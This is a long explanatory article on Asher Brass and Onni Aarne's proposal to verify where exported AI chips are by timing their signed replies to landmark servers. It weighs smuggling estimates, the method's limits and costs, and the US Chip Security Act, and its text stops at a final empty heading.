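# Asher Brass on AI chip location verification and export control enforcement

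## Asher Brass and the problem of tracking exported AI chips

Asher Brass, who also publishes as Asher Brass Gershovich, is a researcher in compute governance, the area of AI policy concerned with who can obtain AI hardware and on what terms. He mainly studies a gap in US export controls. The United States requires a license to sell advanced AI chips (the processors that data centers use to train and run AI models) to certain countries, but no government agency can reliably find out where a chip is once it has left the seller. In 2024 Brass and Onni Aarne, a colleague at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed a partial remedy in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. Trusted servers would time a chip's replies to their messages, and a fast enough reply would show that the chip is not in a restricted country.

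Brass worked in cybersecurity before he began researching AI chips. According to his undated IAPS profile, he was a cybersecurity officer in Unit 8200 of the Israeli Military Intelligence Directorate, a senior technological researcher at the Israeli Prime Minister's Office, and head of the cyber analysis team at Cynerio, a medical device security start-up. He has a degree in political science and international relations from the Open University of Israel. The most recent dated source for his current post, the AI Security Forum's *Speakers* page for a 2025 event, lists him as a senior researcher on the IAPS compute policy team. It also lists him as a co-founder of Heron AI Security, a group that works to protect advanced AI models and their infrastructure, as a fellow at the Israeli nonprofit ALTER, and as an external contributor to the research organization RAND.

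His publications include the location report and IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which he wrote as Brass Gershovich with Erich Grunewald. He also wrote *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a paper on what AI developers should report to governments, with Kolt, Anderljung and seven others.

### What the controls restrict, and where chips slip out

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls. Early controls targeted particular companies, such as the Chinese electronics group Huawei in 2019, or the machines that make chips. In October 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the department extended the controls to all advanced chips with certain characteristics, and a year later it tightened and broadened them. Since then the government has both tightened and loosened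 the controls. In April 2025 Commerce began to require licenses for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had developed to stay within the rules, but it lifted that restriction in July. In December 2025 the government went further and allowed sales of the stronger H200 to China. BIS set out its licensing policy for those sales on January 13, 2026, according to IAPS's *Compute Policy* page.

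The controls restrict where chips go and who owns them much more than who uses them remotely. Grunewald explains in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) that a company in Southeast Asia can generally rent out its chips over the internet to Chinese customers, as long as neither the company nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Physically moving the same chips to China without a license is smuggling.

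Most smuggling begins with a sale that looks lawful. Grunewald told Transformer, in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, that a shell company or a distributor in a third country, such as Malaysia, buys servers and then re-exports them. Moving a lawfully sold chip to an unlicensed place or user is called diversion. In the largest US indictment so far, prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro steered $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that could not store or use so many, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. Chips are even harder to trace inside China, where selling export-controlled chips is not illegal.

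BIS has little information about where chips are after they are sold. Nvidia mostly does not sell finished machines to the final user. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate in December 2026 that computer makers buy the chips, combine them with other companies' components, and sell the machines to data centers or cloud providers, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). The paperwork from each sale lists a buyer and a destination, but it does not change when the server moves. The alternative is to inspect the servers in person. Huang testified that Nvidia became suspicious of one large customer, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, when Megaspeed would not let visiting staff inspect some servers that were still in their boxes.

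### How many chips reach China

In the most thorough public estimate, from April 2026, Epoch AI put the computing power smuggled into China through the end of 2025 at a median of 660,000 Nvidia H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

Epoch AI, a research group, based this figure on two estimates, one of diversion and one of resale. For diversion, it added up the allegations in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced the total to account for false or overstated claims and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter is detected. For resale, it multiplied the number of vendors in the Chinese gray market (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might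 sell in a year (between roughly 200 and 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who don't use middlemen. Simulations that drew random values for the uncertain inputs gave a median of about 530,000 for diversion and 700,000 for resale. The combined estimate is a weighted blend of the two.

The two sides roughly agree, which is some reassurance, though neither is solid. The estimated total depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. It is not far from what has already come out if the authorities and journalists have found 80% of the traffic, but several times larger if they have found 10%. Epoch AI says there is not enough evidence to determine the rate. Supermicro and Megaspeed also make up about nine tenths of the tally of allegations, and Megaspeed's share is in dispute.

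An earlier estimate is of the same order of magnitude. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published a working paper by Grunewald and Tim Fist, which Brass did not co-author, with a median estimate of about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. This is not a fully independent check, because Epoch AI modeled its resale estimate on that paper. Customs data provide a better one. In September 2026 Isabel Juniewicz, writing in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* series, compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Smuggling would produce such a gap, but differences in how the two customs offices record goods in transit would also contribute to some extent.

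Nvidia long maintained that its chips were not being diverted to China, until Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". This was his first public acknowledgment of the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said Nvidia had followed the export rules and could not control how its chips move through the supply chain. Nvidia had put Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, on a no-sell list in June 2025. The committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17, Mollman and Feldman report in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

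The dispute is now over quantity, and the Megaspeed case shows how hard it is to settle by physical counts. According to Grunewald, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, at the government's request, it found about 86,000 and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said that it had found "substantially" all of them by visiting more warehouses, but did not say how many were there, and Jensen Huang has said that Nvidia "counted every one". Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Two people who know the former Megaspeed executive Alice Huang (no relation) told the press that Chinese companies she dealt with had moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. It is unclear how far these overlap with Megaspeed's purchases.

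Reliable location verification would have quickly shown where the 50,000 chips were, at least for those that were switched on and connected. It would not have stopped Megaspeed from renting chips in Southeast Asian data centers to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, because those chips were where they were supposed to be.

### What location verification is for

In their 2024 IAPS report, Brass and Aarne define location verification as verifying where an asset such as an AI chip is by cryptographic or other verifiably secure means, so that whoever checks can trust that nobody has falsified the answer. They class it as a kind of remote attestation, in which a device cryptographically proves its identity or state to a remote party. Mobile phones do something similar when they join a network. Each phone sends a unique number, and the network rejects the phone if that number is on a list of stolen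 handsets. Under Brass and Aarne's scheme, a chip's owner could make a claim about the chip's approximate location that others can check. They stress that the scheme would not permit invasive, one-sided monitoring.

They see five uses for a regulator. First, it could confirm that a chip is *not* in a given place, such as a country under export controls. Investigators could also use chips that fail this test to trace the shippers and shell companies that handled them. Second, it could confirm that a chip *is* in a given place, if there were a chip registry, meaning a central record of each chip's identifier, owner and declared location. Third, it could locate a chip without any prior idea of where it is, and so notice large clusters that someone may be using to train AI models. Fourth, it could identify suspicious chips, such as those that have stopped reporting or that report a location in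 the middle of the Pacific. Fifth, it could use a lasting change in a chip's usual reply time to detect that someone may have moved it, although a data center that changes its internet connection would produce the same signal.

Some of these uses are harder than others, and Brass and Aarne define two problems. The General Geolocation Problem is to find a chip anywhere in the world, securely and well enough to serve all five uses. They leave several parts of it unsolved. The Anti-Smuggling Geolocation Problem covers only the first use, showing that a chip is not in a restricted country. They think a solution to this second problem is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible.

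Spotting a cluster of chips and enforcing an export ban differ mostly in the precision they require. To spot a cluster, a regulator needs to locate chips to within a few kilometers. To enforce an export ban, it is often enough to know the country. For a chip in central Tokyo, the regulator only needs proof that it is too close to Osaka to be in Shanghai. This is harder near some borders. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a method with an error of several hundred kilometers cannot show which of the two a chip is in.

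### Three ways to locate a chip

Brass and Aarne sort the available methods into three families. The figures below are theirs.

| Family | How it works | Typical precision | Resistance to falsification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset-reported | The chip works out its own position from outside signals, as with GPS, and reports it | About 3 to 100 m | Poor: researchers built a GPS spoofing attack for about $200 |
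| Topology-based | Nearby cell towers, wifi networks or the chip's internet address indicate where it is | About 50 to 500 m in most urban areas | Poor: one demonstration cost under $120 |
| Delay-based | Servers in known places, called landmarks, limit how far away the chip can be by timing its replies | About 10 to 1,000 km | Better, though a capable adversary can still manipulate it |

The precise methods are easy to fool. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, and researchers at the University of Texas at Austin once used fake ones to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting a problem. Some receivers resist spoofing, but they tend to need extra antennas or other hardware that a crowded chip has little room for, and encrypted GPS is reserved for the military. GPS also works poorly inside data centers, where metal and radio interference block the satellite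 signals. The topology-based methods rely on old, insecure network protocols and would typically need an antenna too.

Timing is much less precise, and the lower figure of 10 km also assumes many well-placed landmarks. However, false data cannot make a signal travel faster than light, and the method probably needs no new hardware on the chip. For export controls, Brass and Aarne accept the loss of precision and choose delay-based methods.

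### Who might cheat

How secure the method has to be depends on who holds the chip. Brass and Aarne borrow three classes of adversary from an earlier report by Aarne, Fist and Caleb Withers.

A *minimally adversarial* chip holder, such as a US technology company, spends little on cheating and is very averse to being caught. Almost any method of checking location is enough for this class, including GPS, cell towers, or timing exchanges with public servers, because the threat of punishment is the main deterrent.

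A *covertly adversarial* holder will spend substantial resources to defeat the check but wants to avoid getting caught. Examples include international shell companies and large firms with suspicious ties to hostile governments. Brass and Aarne consider GPS and the topology-based methods inadequate against these holders. They think delay-based verification would probably deter them, because a cheating holder would have to keep its false locations consistent all the time. A chip registry and more landmarks near sensitive borders would make that harder.

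An *openly adversarial* holder, such as a rogue state or its intelligence service, spends heavily and does not care who finds out. None of the three families is adequate against such an opponent, and Brass and Aarne claim only that delay-based checks would raise the cost of running an illicit cluster and occasionally catch someone.

The front companies in the smuggling cases look like covert adversaries, so the claim that such adversaries would "probably" be deterred is the one that matters for export controls. Brass and Aarne based it on reasoning about incentives and did not test it against anyone who was trying to cheat. In the same IAPS report, they list "exceptionally secure software and/or hardware" as the protection needed against covert adversaries, and concede that even the best delay-based methods will not always reliably locate chips held by them.

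## How reply times show where a chip cannot be

The check that Brass and Aarne propose combines a cryptographic proof that a particular chip answered a message with a measurement of how long the answer took. The chip could sign an answer from anywhere in the world, so the timing is needed to limit how far it can be from the server. The proof rules out a quick answer from some other computer near the server.

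### One check from start to finish

The landmark sends the chip a challenge, which is a number it has never used before. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has, and sends the signature back. The signature tells the landmark which chip replied, and because the number is new, a recording of an old reply is useless. The landmark also measures the round-trip time and halves it to get the one-way time, T. The IAPS report then gives the greatest possible distance between the chip and the landmark as

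D = 200 × T

where D is in kilometers and T in milliseconds. Light travels through fiber-optic cable at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, roughly 200,000 km per second, which is 200 km per millisecond. If T is 5 ms, the chip cannot be more than 1,000 km away. On a map this is a circle around the landmark, with the chip somewhere inside it. If several landmarks time the same chip, it must be where all their circles overlap.

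D is an upper limit, and usually a loose one, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. Brass and Aarne give the example of a packet from Moscow to New York that passes through St. Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, and covers 11,050 km instead of 7,500 km. The time a chip needs to compute its signature also counts as travel time. These delays make the circle larger than it needs to be, but never too small.

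A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near, but a slow reply can come from a chip at any distance. In Brass and Aarne's data, a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, and one between Seoul and Bratislava took about 349 ms, although Bratislava is about nine times farther away. Half of 356 ms is 178 ms, which gives a D of 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so the reply time measured from a landmark in Seoul would not rule out any location for a chip in Shanghai. The same is true of any round trip longer than 200 ms.

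In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) call round-trip time "one-sided evidence" because whoever controls the machine can add delay but cannot get the time below what the distance requires. A landmark can therefore repeat the challenge many times and keep only the fastest reply, since one fast reply is enough to limit how far away the machine can be.

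### Tokyo, Shanghai and a landmark in Osaka

Brass and Aarne illustrate the method with a Japanese company that buys a controlled chip. They assume the nearest landmark is in Osaka and take their reply times from WonderNetwork's *Global Ping Statistics*, a public table of average delays between servers in different cities.

In the honest case, the company installs the chip in central Tokyo. The one-way time to Osaka is 4.665 ms, so the chip is within 933 km of Osaka, and Brass and Aarne conclude that it is not in China. In the dishonest case, the company resells the chip to a restricted buyer, who installs it in Shanghai. The one-way time is now 24.24 ms, so the chip could be anywhere within 4,848 km of Osaka, an area that includes all of Japan and much of China. An investigator then has a reason to ask about the chip, because the reply time cannot rule out China, though it does not show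 that the chip is there.

In general, the landmark must be farther than D from the nearest restricted territory. The IAPS report expresses this as min(‖L − R‖) > D, where R is a restricted location and L is "a given geographic location". For the rule to prove anything, L has to be the landmark, because D is measured from the landmark.

Brass and Aarne do not say how narrowly the Tokyo chip passes. The distances in this paragraph and the next come from map coordinates, not their report. The Chinese territory nearest to Osaka is the area around Fangchuan, a village where China, North Korea and Russia meet. It is about 960 km away, closer than Shanghai. The chip's reply time therefore rules out China by less than 30 km. A one-way time of 4.8 ms instead of 4.665 ms would have been too slow to rule it out.

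The result also depends on the assumption that the signal traveled through fiber. Brass and Aarne mention a stricter version but do not apply it to their example. It uses the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. At that speed, the Tokyo chip's 4.665 ms gives a D of about 1,400 km. Shanghai is roughly 1,360 km from Osaka, so the same reply no longer excludes Shanghai, let alone Fangchuan. Excluding China at the stricter limit would require a one-way time of no more than 3.2 ms.

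The Osaka reply time does not rule out North Korea at either speed, because parts of the country's east coast are less than 900 km from Osaka, inside the 933 km circle. Brass and Aarne acknowledge this in a footnote, but argue that North Korea is so cut off from the global internet that a chip there is extremely unlikely to reach Osaka in under 5 ms, and that its traffic would look odd in other ways. Their argument is sensible, but it relies on the state of North Korean networks rather than the speed of light, so the Tokyo chip still does not meet their own coverage condition for North Korea. A landmark in Tokyo would fix this, because a chip in the same city could answer it within about a millisecond.

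### Why honest chips fail

Brass and Aarne expect that under the stricter limit, chips that report their location honestly would often fail to prove it, "perhaps even in more than 50% of cases". They base this on "a moderate amount of experimentation" with real ping times but do not publish the sample, so the figure is a rough estimate rather than a measured rate. They give no comparable figure for the fiber limit.

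Measurements of ordinary internet traffic make the warning plausible. According to *Towards a Speed of Light Internet* (2015), the median ping covered distance at about a quarter of the speed of light in a vacuum, or 75 km per millisecond. At that speed, D is about 2.7 times the true distance under the fiber limit and four times under the vacuum limit. A landmark in Osaka could then rule out China for a typical chip only if the chip were within about 360 km under the fiber limit, or 240 km under the vacuum limit. Tokyo, about 400 km away, passes the fiber test only because its link to Osaka is somewhat faster than the median.

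Martínez, Hernández and colleagues (2023) found in *Round Trip Time (RTT) Delay in the Internet* that delays had generally fallen over the previous decade, but important differences remained between countries. Honest owners in badly connected countries would probably fail location checks most often.

Calibration can reduce the failures. Landmarks can time each other repeatedly to learn how slow the network normally is in their region, then draw smaller circles on that basis. These circles are reliable only if nobody has a faster connection than normal. Brass and Aarne point out that most academic work on the subject assumes this, often without saying so.

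The other way is to put landmarks closer to the chips. Brass and Aarne think several landmarks each would be enough for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, which are mostly far from restricted countries. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, they expect each major city or subregion to need its own. They estimate a worldwide total of several dozen at most. Transformer reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500.

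Alpay and Alpay's tests show how much the density of landmarks matters. They rented machines with Nvidia chips and timed network connections between them and computers in known places. For one machine in Sofia, the tightest limit placed it only within 3,168 km of a landmark. The test rejected nine distant cities, including New York and Mumbai, but accepted both Sofia and Reykjavik. For a machine with a B200, a recent Nvidia chip, they used 169 volunteer-hosted probes of the RIPE Atlas measurement network. The nearest probe got a reply in 0.79 ms, which put the machine within 79 km of it. Together, the probes placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data center and rejected all 11 false locations.

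This is good evidence that timing can work to within tens of kilometers where there are many landmarks nearby. However, the false locations were scattered around the globe, so the test did not include a hard case like Gdansk and Kaliningrad. Nobody was trying to cheat, and Alpay and Alpay timed the host's network connection rather than a signed reply from the chip itself.

### What the chip needs

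To sign its reply, each chip needs its own secret key, protected storage for that key, and a security processor that can use the key without revealing it to the rest of the machine. It also needs software to exchange messages with the landmarks. Brass and Aarne believe current Nvidia and AMD chips already have suitable security modules, so a firmware update would probably be enough.

Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* supports their claim about the key. According to the document, the company fuses a private signing key into each Blackwell data center chip during manufacture and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host machine. Customers already use the key for remote attestation. Before a customer sends confidential data to a rented chip, an Nvidia service checks a signed report on the chip's hardware and state. This check normally happens once, at startup.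 A location check would have to repeat the exchange periodically and measure how long it takes.

That clock can belong to the landmark. If the landmark both sends the challenge and times the reply, the chip does not need its own clock, which would be hard to secure. The chip needs a reliable clock only if it is meant to enforce a rule itself, for instance by shutting down when it has not recently proved its location.

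Having the landmark do the measuring is also safer than having the chip do it. Scott Best of the chip security company Rambus explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that a chip which measures its own distance from outside servers can be exchanging messages with impostor servers inside its own data center. He proposes that the servers authenticate themselves as well, to a security processor that handles the network traffic directly.

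People have built working versions of this method. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, note a rudimentary prototype on Nvidia's H100, and Transformer reports that it used rented Google cloud servers as landmarks. Nvidia has also developed optional software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*.

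The literature is more cautious than Brass and Aarne's discussion of a firmware update, because a version that works may not be secure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes delay checks in software as feasible in the near term, but says that versions with strong tamper resistance still need research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that the H100 seems to have a safeguard against reinstalling old firmware, which would let an owner undo the update, but that this safeguard is probably not secure enough and new chips could be needed.

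### What can break the inference

Added delay does the least harm to an export check. It makes the circle of possible locations bigger, so the chip fails the check, which works against a smuggler. Brass and Aarne therefore recommend a hard time limit. If a reply takes longer, for any reason, the chip has not proved that it is outside a restricted country. Delay does more harm when a regulator wants to find a chip anywhere in the world, because uneven delays can shift the estimate to the wrong region.

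Brass and Aarne worry more about connections that are faster than normal, since these can make a chip seem closer than it is. This concern applies fully to calibrated circles but much less to the plain formula, which already assumes a perfect, straight cable. Even over such a cable, a signal from Shanghai would need at least 6.8 ms to reach Osaka, which is above the 4.8 ms limit for excluding China. A chip in Shanghai could pass only if its signal traveled faster than light does in fiber, and in that case they would fall back on the vacuum limit.

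A compromised landmark is worse, because it can report a short time it never measured and so clear a chip in a restricted country. An honest mistake has the same effect. One of Alpay and Alpay's 169 probes reported a physically impossible reply time, apparently because its owner had registered it in the wrong place. They could discard it because the other 168 were consistent with each other. An export check that relies on one nearby landmark has no other readings to compare against.

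If someone extracts a chip's key, another device near the landmark can use it to sign the challenge. The check then locates the key rather than the chip, even if the timing is perfectly accurate. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, points out in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that the key is a tiny part of the chip and very difficult to remove, but that a motivated actor with highly specialized tools might still try. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against physical tampering, potentially by states, among the problems that researchers still have to solve. Brass and Aarne's report concentrates on the distance measurement and says that the cryptographic design has numerous open questions.

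### Fingerprints instead of keys

One proposed answer is to identify a chip by something that nobody can copy from it. No two chips are exactly alike, and small physical differences affect how fast their parts run. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, used these differences to identify graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells. Their program makes the many small processors inside a GPU race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach the counter varies between GPUs and serves as the fingerprint.

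An owner could record a fixed fingerprint once and replay it, so it would be no safer than a stolen key. Tee and Happel's program therefore takes a number, called a seed, and produces a different fingerprint for each seed on the same GPU. The regulator would record each GPU's fingerprints for many secret seeds before sale, and later use each seed as a challenge only once.

They ran the program ten times with each of two seeds on each of 24 rented H200 chips of the same model, for 480 runs in all. They used eight of every ten runs as the record and the other two as tests. A single test run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs matched it every time (95% confidence interval from 98.5% to 100%). Alpay and Alpay had also used timing differences to tell chips apart, but they compared different products, which is an easier task.

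The result is promising for identification, but it does not yet help much with location. To show that a chip is outside China, a landmark in Osaka must receive its reply within 9.6 ms. Each fingerprint run takes about 2.9 seconds, roughly 300 times that limit. The landmark could subtract the expected running time, but a 1% variation, or 29 ms, would make the distance uncertain by 2,900 km. Tee and Happel identify this problem themselves. An owner who found a faster way to compute the fingerprint could also use the time saved to hide a greater distance.

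They also acknowledge other gaps. Twenty-four chips is a small sample when one company, Megaspeed, imported at least 136,000. They do not yet know whether a fingerprint survives shipping, restarts, temperature changes and years of use, and they have not ruled out that an adversary could simulate it, so for now the check still depends on keys.

### Whether an imperfect check deters

Brass and Aarne accept that motivated and sophisticated adversaries could probably get around location verification, but argue that "something is better than nothing". They compare it to an email spam filter, which stops most crude messages and which everyone uses even though it misses the cleverest ones. Some smugglers would miscalculate, report an absurd location and get caught.

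The comparison with spam is weak in one respect, because spam comes from many careless senders, while Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about nine tenths of the smuggling in Epoch AI's tally of allegations. If these large operations are careful, a filter that catches only careless smugglers would miss most of the chips.

But big smuggling operations can be surprisingly crude. Avellar and Grunewald describe how the alleged Supermicro smugglers prepared for an inspection. According to the indictment, they replaced servers they had already sent to China with non-working replicas that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. A dummy server that can fool an inspector still cannot sign a challenge. This case is probably the best evidence for Brass and Aarne's view, although smugglers who expected a signed challenge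 would presumably have planned for one.

False alarms are a bigger problem for the comparison. If 50 out of 1,000 chips are in China and all 50 fail the check, but half of the other 950 fail too, investigators have 525 suspect chips, and fewer than one in ten of them is in China. AI Frontiers suggests that deliberately slowed replies would be noticeable, because the possible area might cover the whole globe. But the ordinary connection between Seoul and Shanghai is slow enough to produce the same result without tampering, and Brass and Aarne concede that it would be very difficult to tell a bad network from a dishonest owner.

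Their two supporting measures, a chip registry and more landmarks, address this directly, and the case for deterrence depends more on them than on the spam filter. If a chip is registered in Tokyo and there is a landmark there, the chip should be able to reply quickly, so a slow reply suggests that it is somewhere else. To avoid slow replies, a cheat would have to register its chips close to where they really are, which is difficult if they are in Shanghai. More landmarks also mean more machines to protect, and Brass and Aarne warn that those within easy reach of a hostile government are the most exposed.

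A registry also helps with chips that do not reply. The check cannot detect a chip in a crate or a warehouse, as Avellar and Grunewald stress, and without a list of all the chips nobody would know which ones had never come online. They rate delay-based checks as highly effective, but recommend them as a first line of detection, with video or on-site inspections to follow up anomalies. They also propose that BIS pick chips from a registry at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to a nearby US embassy or trade office, a test that an honest owner could pass even with a bad internet connection.

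The registry is hard to keep accurate after a resale, which is when most diversion happens. Avellar and Grunewald say this would require cooperation from re-exporters and foreign governments, and may not be feasible in some countries.

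## From the 2024 proposal to the Chip Security Act

Brass and Aarne argue in the 2024 IAPS report that the location check is cheap, that chip makers can add it to existing chips, and that its results would help investigators. They also argue that better tracking could help trade, because a government that can tell where chips are has less reason to ban sales to whole countries. The accuracy of these claims matters because Congress is now close to passing a version of the proposal.

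### What the check would cost

Brass and Aarne estimated that the scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A footnote gives "extremely tentative" figures of $1,500 to $3,000 to set up each landmark server, then $2,000 to $6,500 a year per server for data center fees and maintenance. At those prices, 40 landmarks would cost between $300,000 and $900,000 over three years, so the total is plausible if several dozen landmarks are enough. But the footnote leaves out the cost of the engineers who would write the software and the officials who would act on the results.

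IAPS later arrived at a much higher estimate, which Transformer reports as 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Both the number of servers and the price of each have gone up. Transformer does not break down the $25,000, but a later IAPS implementation paper that builds on Brass and Aarne's report may explain why the number of servers grew. The paper names no authors and gives no costs. It cites one study that located machines in Europe to within 100 km using 80 landmarks, and another that needed 450 for similar precision in the United States. Brass and Aarne had counted on only several landmarks for all of North America, where a rough location is enough. The implementation paper also calls for extra landmarks near sensitive borders, and enough overall that the system still works if an adversary takes over a few.

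Even $12.5 million a year is small compared with the smuggling, at half a percent of the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Supermicro indictment. Renting existing cloud servers, as the H100 prototype did, might lower the cost.

The landmarks are only part of the cost. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff to administer the proposed law, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. It expected the law's mandates on private companies to cost less than $214 million a year, the threshold above which federal law treats such a mandate as expensive. However, that estimate covers only the cost of giving the government information on request. Conditions on an export license do not legally count as mandates, so CBO left out whatever companies would spend on the tracking itself. There is fairly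 good evidence that the check is cheap for the government, but nobody has shown that it is cheap for chip makers and their customers.

### What a firmware update can and cannot do

Brass and Aarne's second claim, that makers can add the check through a firmware update, is plausible for recent Nvidia chips, which already hold a suitable key. But according to the implementation paper, most AI chips cannot exchange messages with a landmark on their own, so the server's ordinary processor has to relay them, and the design must stop that processor from copying the chip's credentials. The paper adds that the owner has to open the data center's firewall, which would normally block messages from an outside landmark.

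An update therefore makes the check possible, but the owner has to cooperate. A legitimate data center's operator probably will if there is a penalty for refusing. Someone who already has smuggled chips has no reason to install the update, so the chips already in China would stay about as hard to find as they are now. The check would mostly help with chips that makers haven't sold yet.

### How many of the flagged chips are smuggled

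The value of the results depends heavily on how often chips that haven't been diverted fail the check. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a company has exported 10,000 chips, smugglers have diverted 200 of them, and all 200 fail.

If half of the 9,800 honest chips fail too, investigators have 5,100 flagged chips, about 4% of them diverted. That is only twice the 2% rate they would get by picking chips at random, so the list is close to useless without other evidence. If just 5% of the honest chips fail, investigators have 690 flagged chips, about 29% of them diverted, which is a much more useful list.

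The implementation paper proposes to reduce false alarms by comparing results over hours or days and flagging a chip only if its readings are consistently suspicious. This should prevent false alarms caused by temporary congestion. It would not help an honest data center whose traffic always takes a roundabout route, because its replies would be just as slow the next day. For those cases, the paper suggests tracing the route or asking the internet provider.

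The paper also proposes calibrating distances with a curve that about 95% of the measurements between landmarks fall under. The other 5% come from connections faster than the curve allows, so some of the 200 diverted chips might pass.

Counting chips, however, probably exaggerates the work for investigators. Chips in the same data center share an internet connection, so they will tend to fail together. The 490 false alarms in the better case could all come from one badly connected building, which a single visit could clear.

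### Investigating, slowing or disabling a chip

Brass and Aarne mention stronger responses than an investigation. A chip could stop working if nobody can verify its location, much as some printers don't accept cartridges sold in another region. It could also run with reduced capabilities, such as slower connections to other chips, until the owner shows that the activity is legitimate. They describe remote lockdown and throttling as future possibilities, once chips have the necessary mechanisms, and their report doesn't cover how to design them.

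False alarms do much more harm when chips shut down automatically, because an honest data center loses its business until the mistake is corrected, whereas a needless inspection wastes a day of an investigator's time. In the better of the two invented cases, automatic shutdown would disable 490 lawful chips to stop 200 smuggled ones. The implementation paper supports throttling or deactivation as an incentive to comply, but only after the system has been thoroughly validated, and says this may require tamper-resistant hardware in future chips.

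Brass and Aarne also leave open who should verify chip locations, naming chip makers and agencies such as BIS as candidates. A maker knows its own chips but earns money from the buyers it would have to report, and foreign customers may not want a US agency in regular contact with their servers. Brass and Aarne also ask what oversight would keep the scheme from infringing on personal or civil liberties, whether US or international law would prevent it, and what can be learned from past efforts to track nuclear materials and firearms.

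A circle hundreds of kilometers wide reveals very little about a chip's owner. More landmarks would make the check more reliable and reduce false alarms, but they would also locate the chip more precisely, which Brass and Aarne note may raise privacy concerns.

### Whether tracking would replace bans

The claim about trade is the most speculative of the four because it is a prediction about what governments will do with better information. It has nonetheless been popular in Congress. The Senate's Chip Security Act, as introduced, expresses the same hope that detecting smuggling could allow more flexible controls and larger shipments to partner countries. A more recent House version asks the Commerce Department to recommend such changes but does not require it to make any.

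So far lawmakers want tracking in addition to bans. They have paired the bill with the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). This is consistent with Brass and Aarne's argument, since tracking was never going to make sales to China itself acceptable. A fair test of the argument would be whether the US government eases license requirements for countries such as Malaysia once it can verify that chips stay there.

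### From a think tank report to a bill

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the government to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" to keep chips out of countries of concern, Transformer reports. This is the narrower of Brass and Aarne's two problems, showing that a chip is *not* in a particular place. The instruction to explore these features did not commit anyone to any specific action.

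Eight House members from both parties had already gone further on May 15, 2025, when they introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require makers to include location verification technology in AI chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, led the bill with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, sponsored the Senate version. Foster had earlier told Reuters that he planned a bill that would also stop unlicensed chips from booting up.

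It is unclear how much of this goes back to Brass and Aarne. The bill's current text lists "ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server" among the acceptable methods and specifies software or firmware, which matches both their method and their vocabulary. But "landmark" was already a common term in research on locating computers, and Aarne had discussed location verification in his earlier report with Fist and Withers. Brass and Aarne's report predates the bill, so its arguments for the method are not an endorsement of the law.

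### What the bill would require

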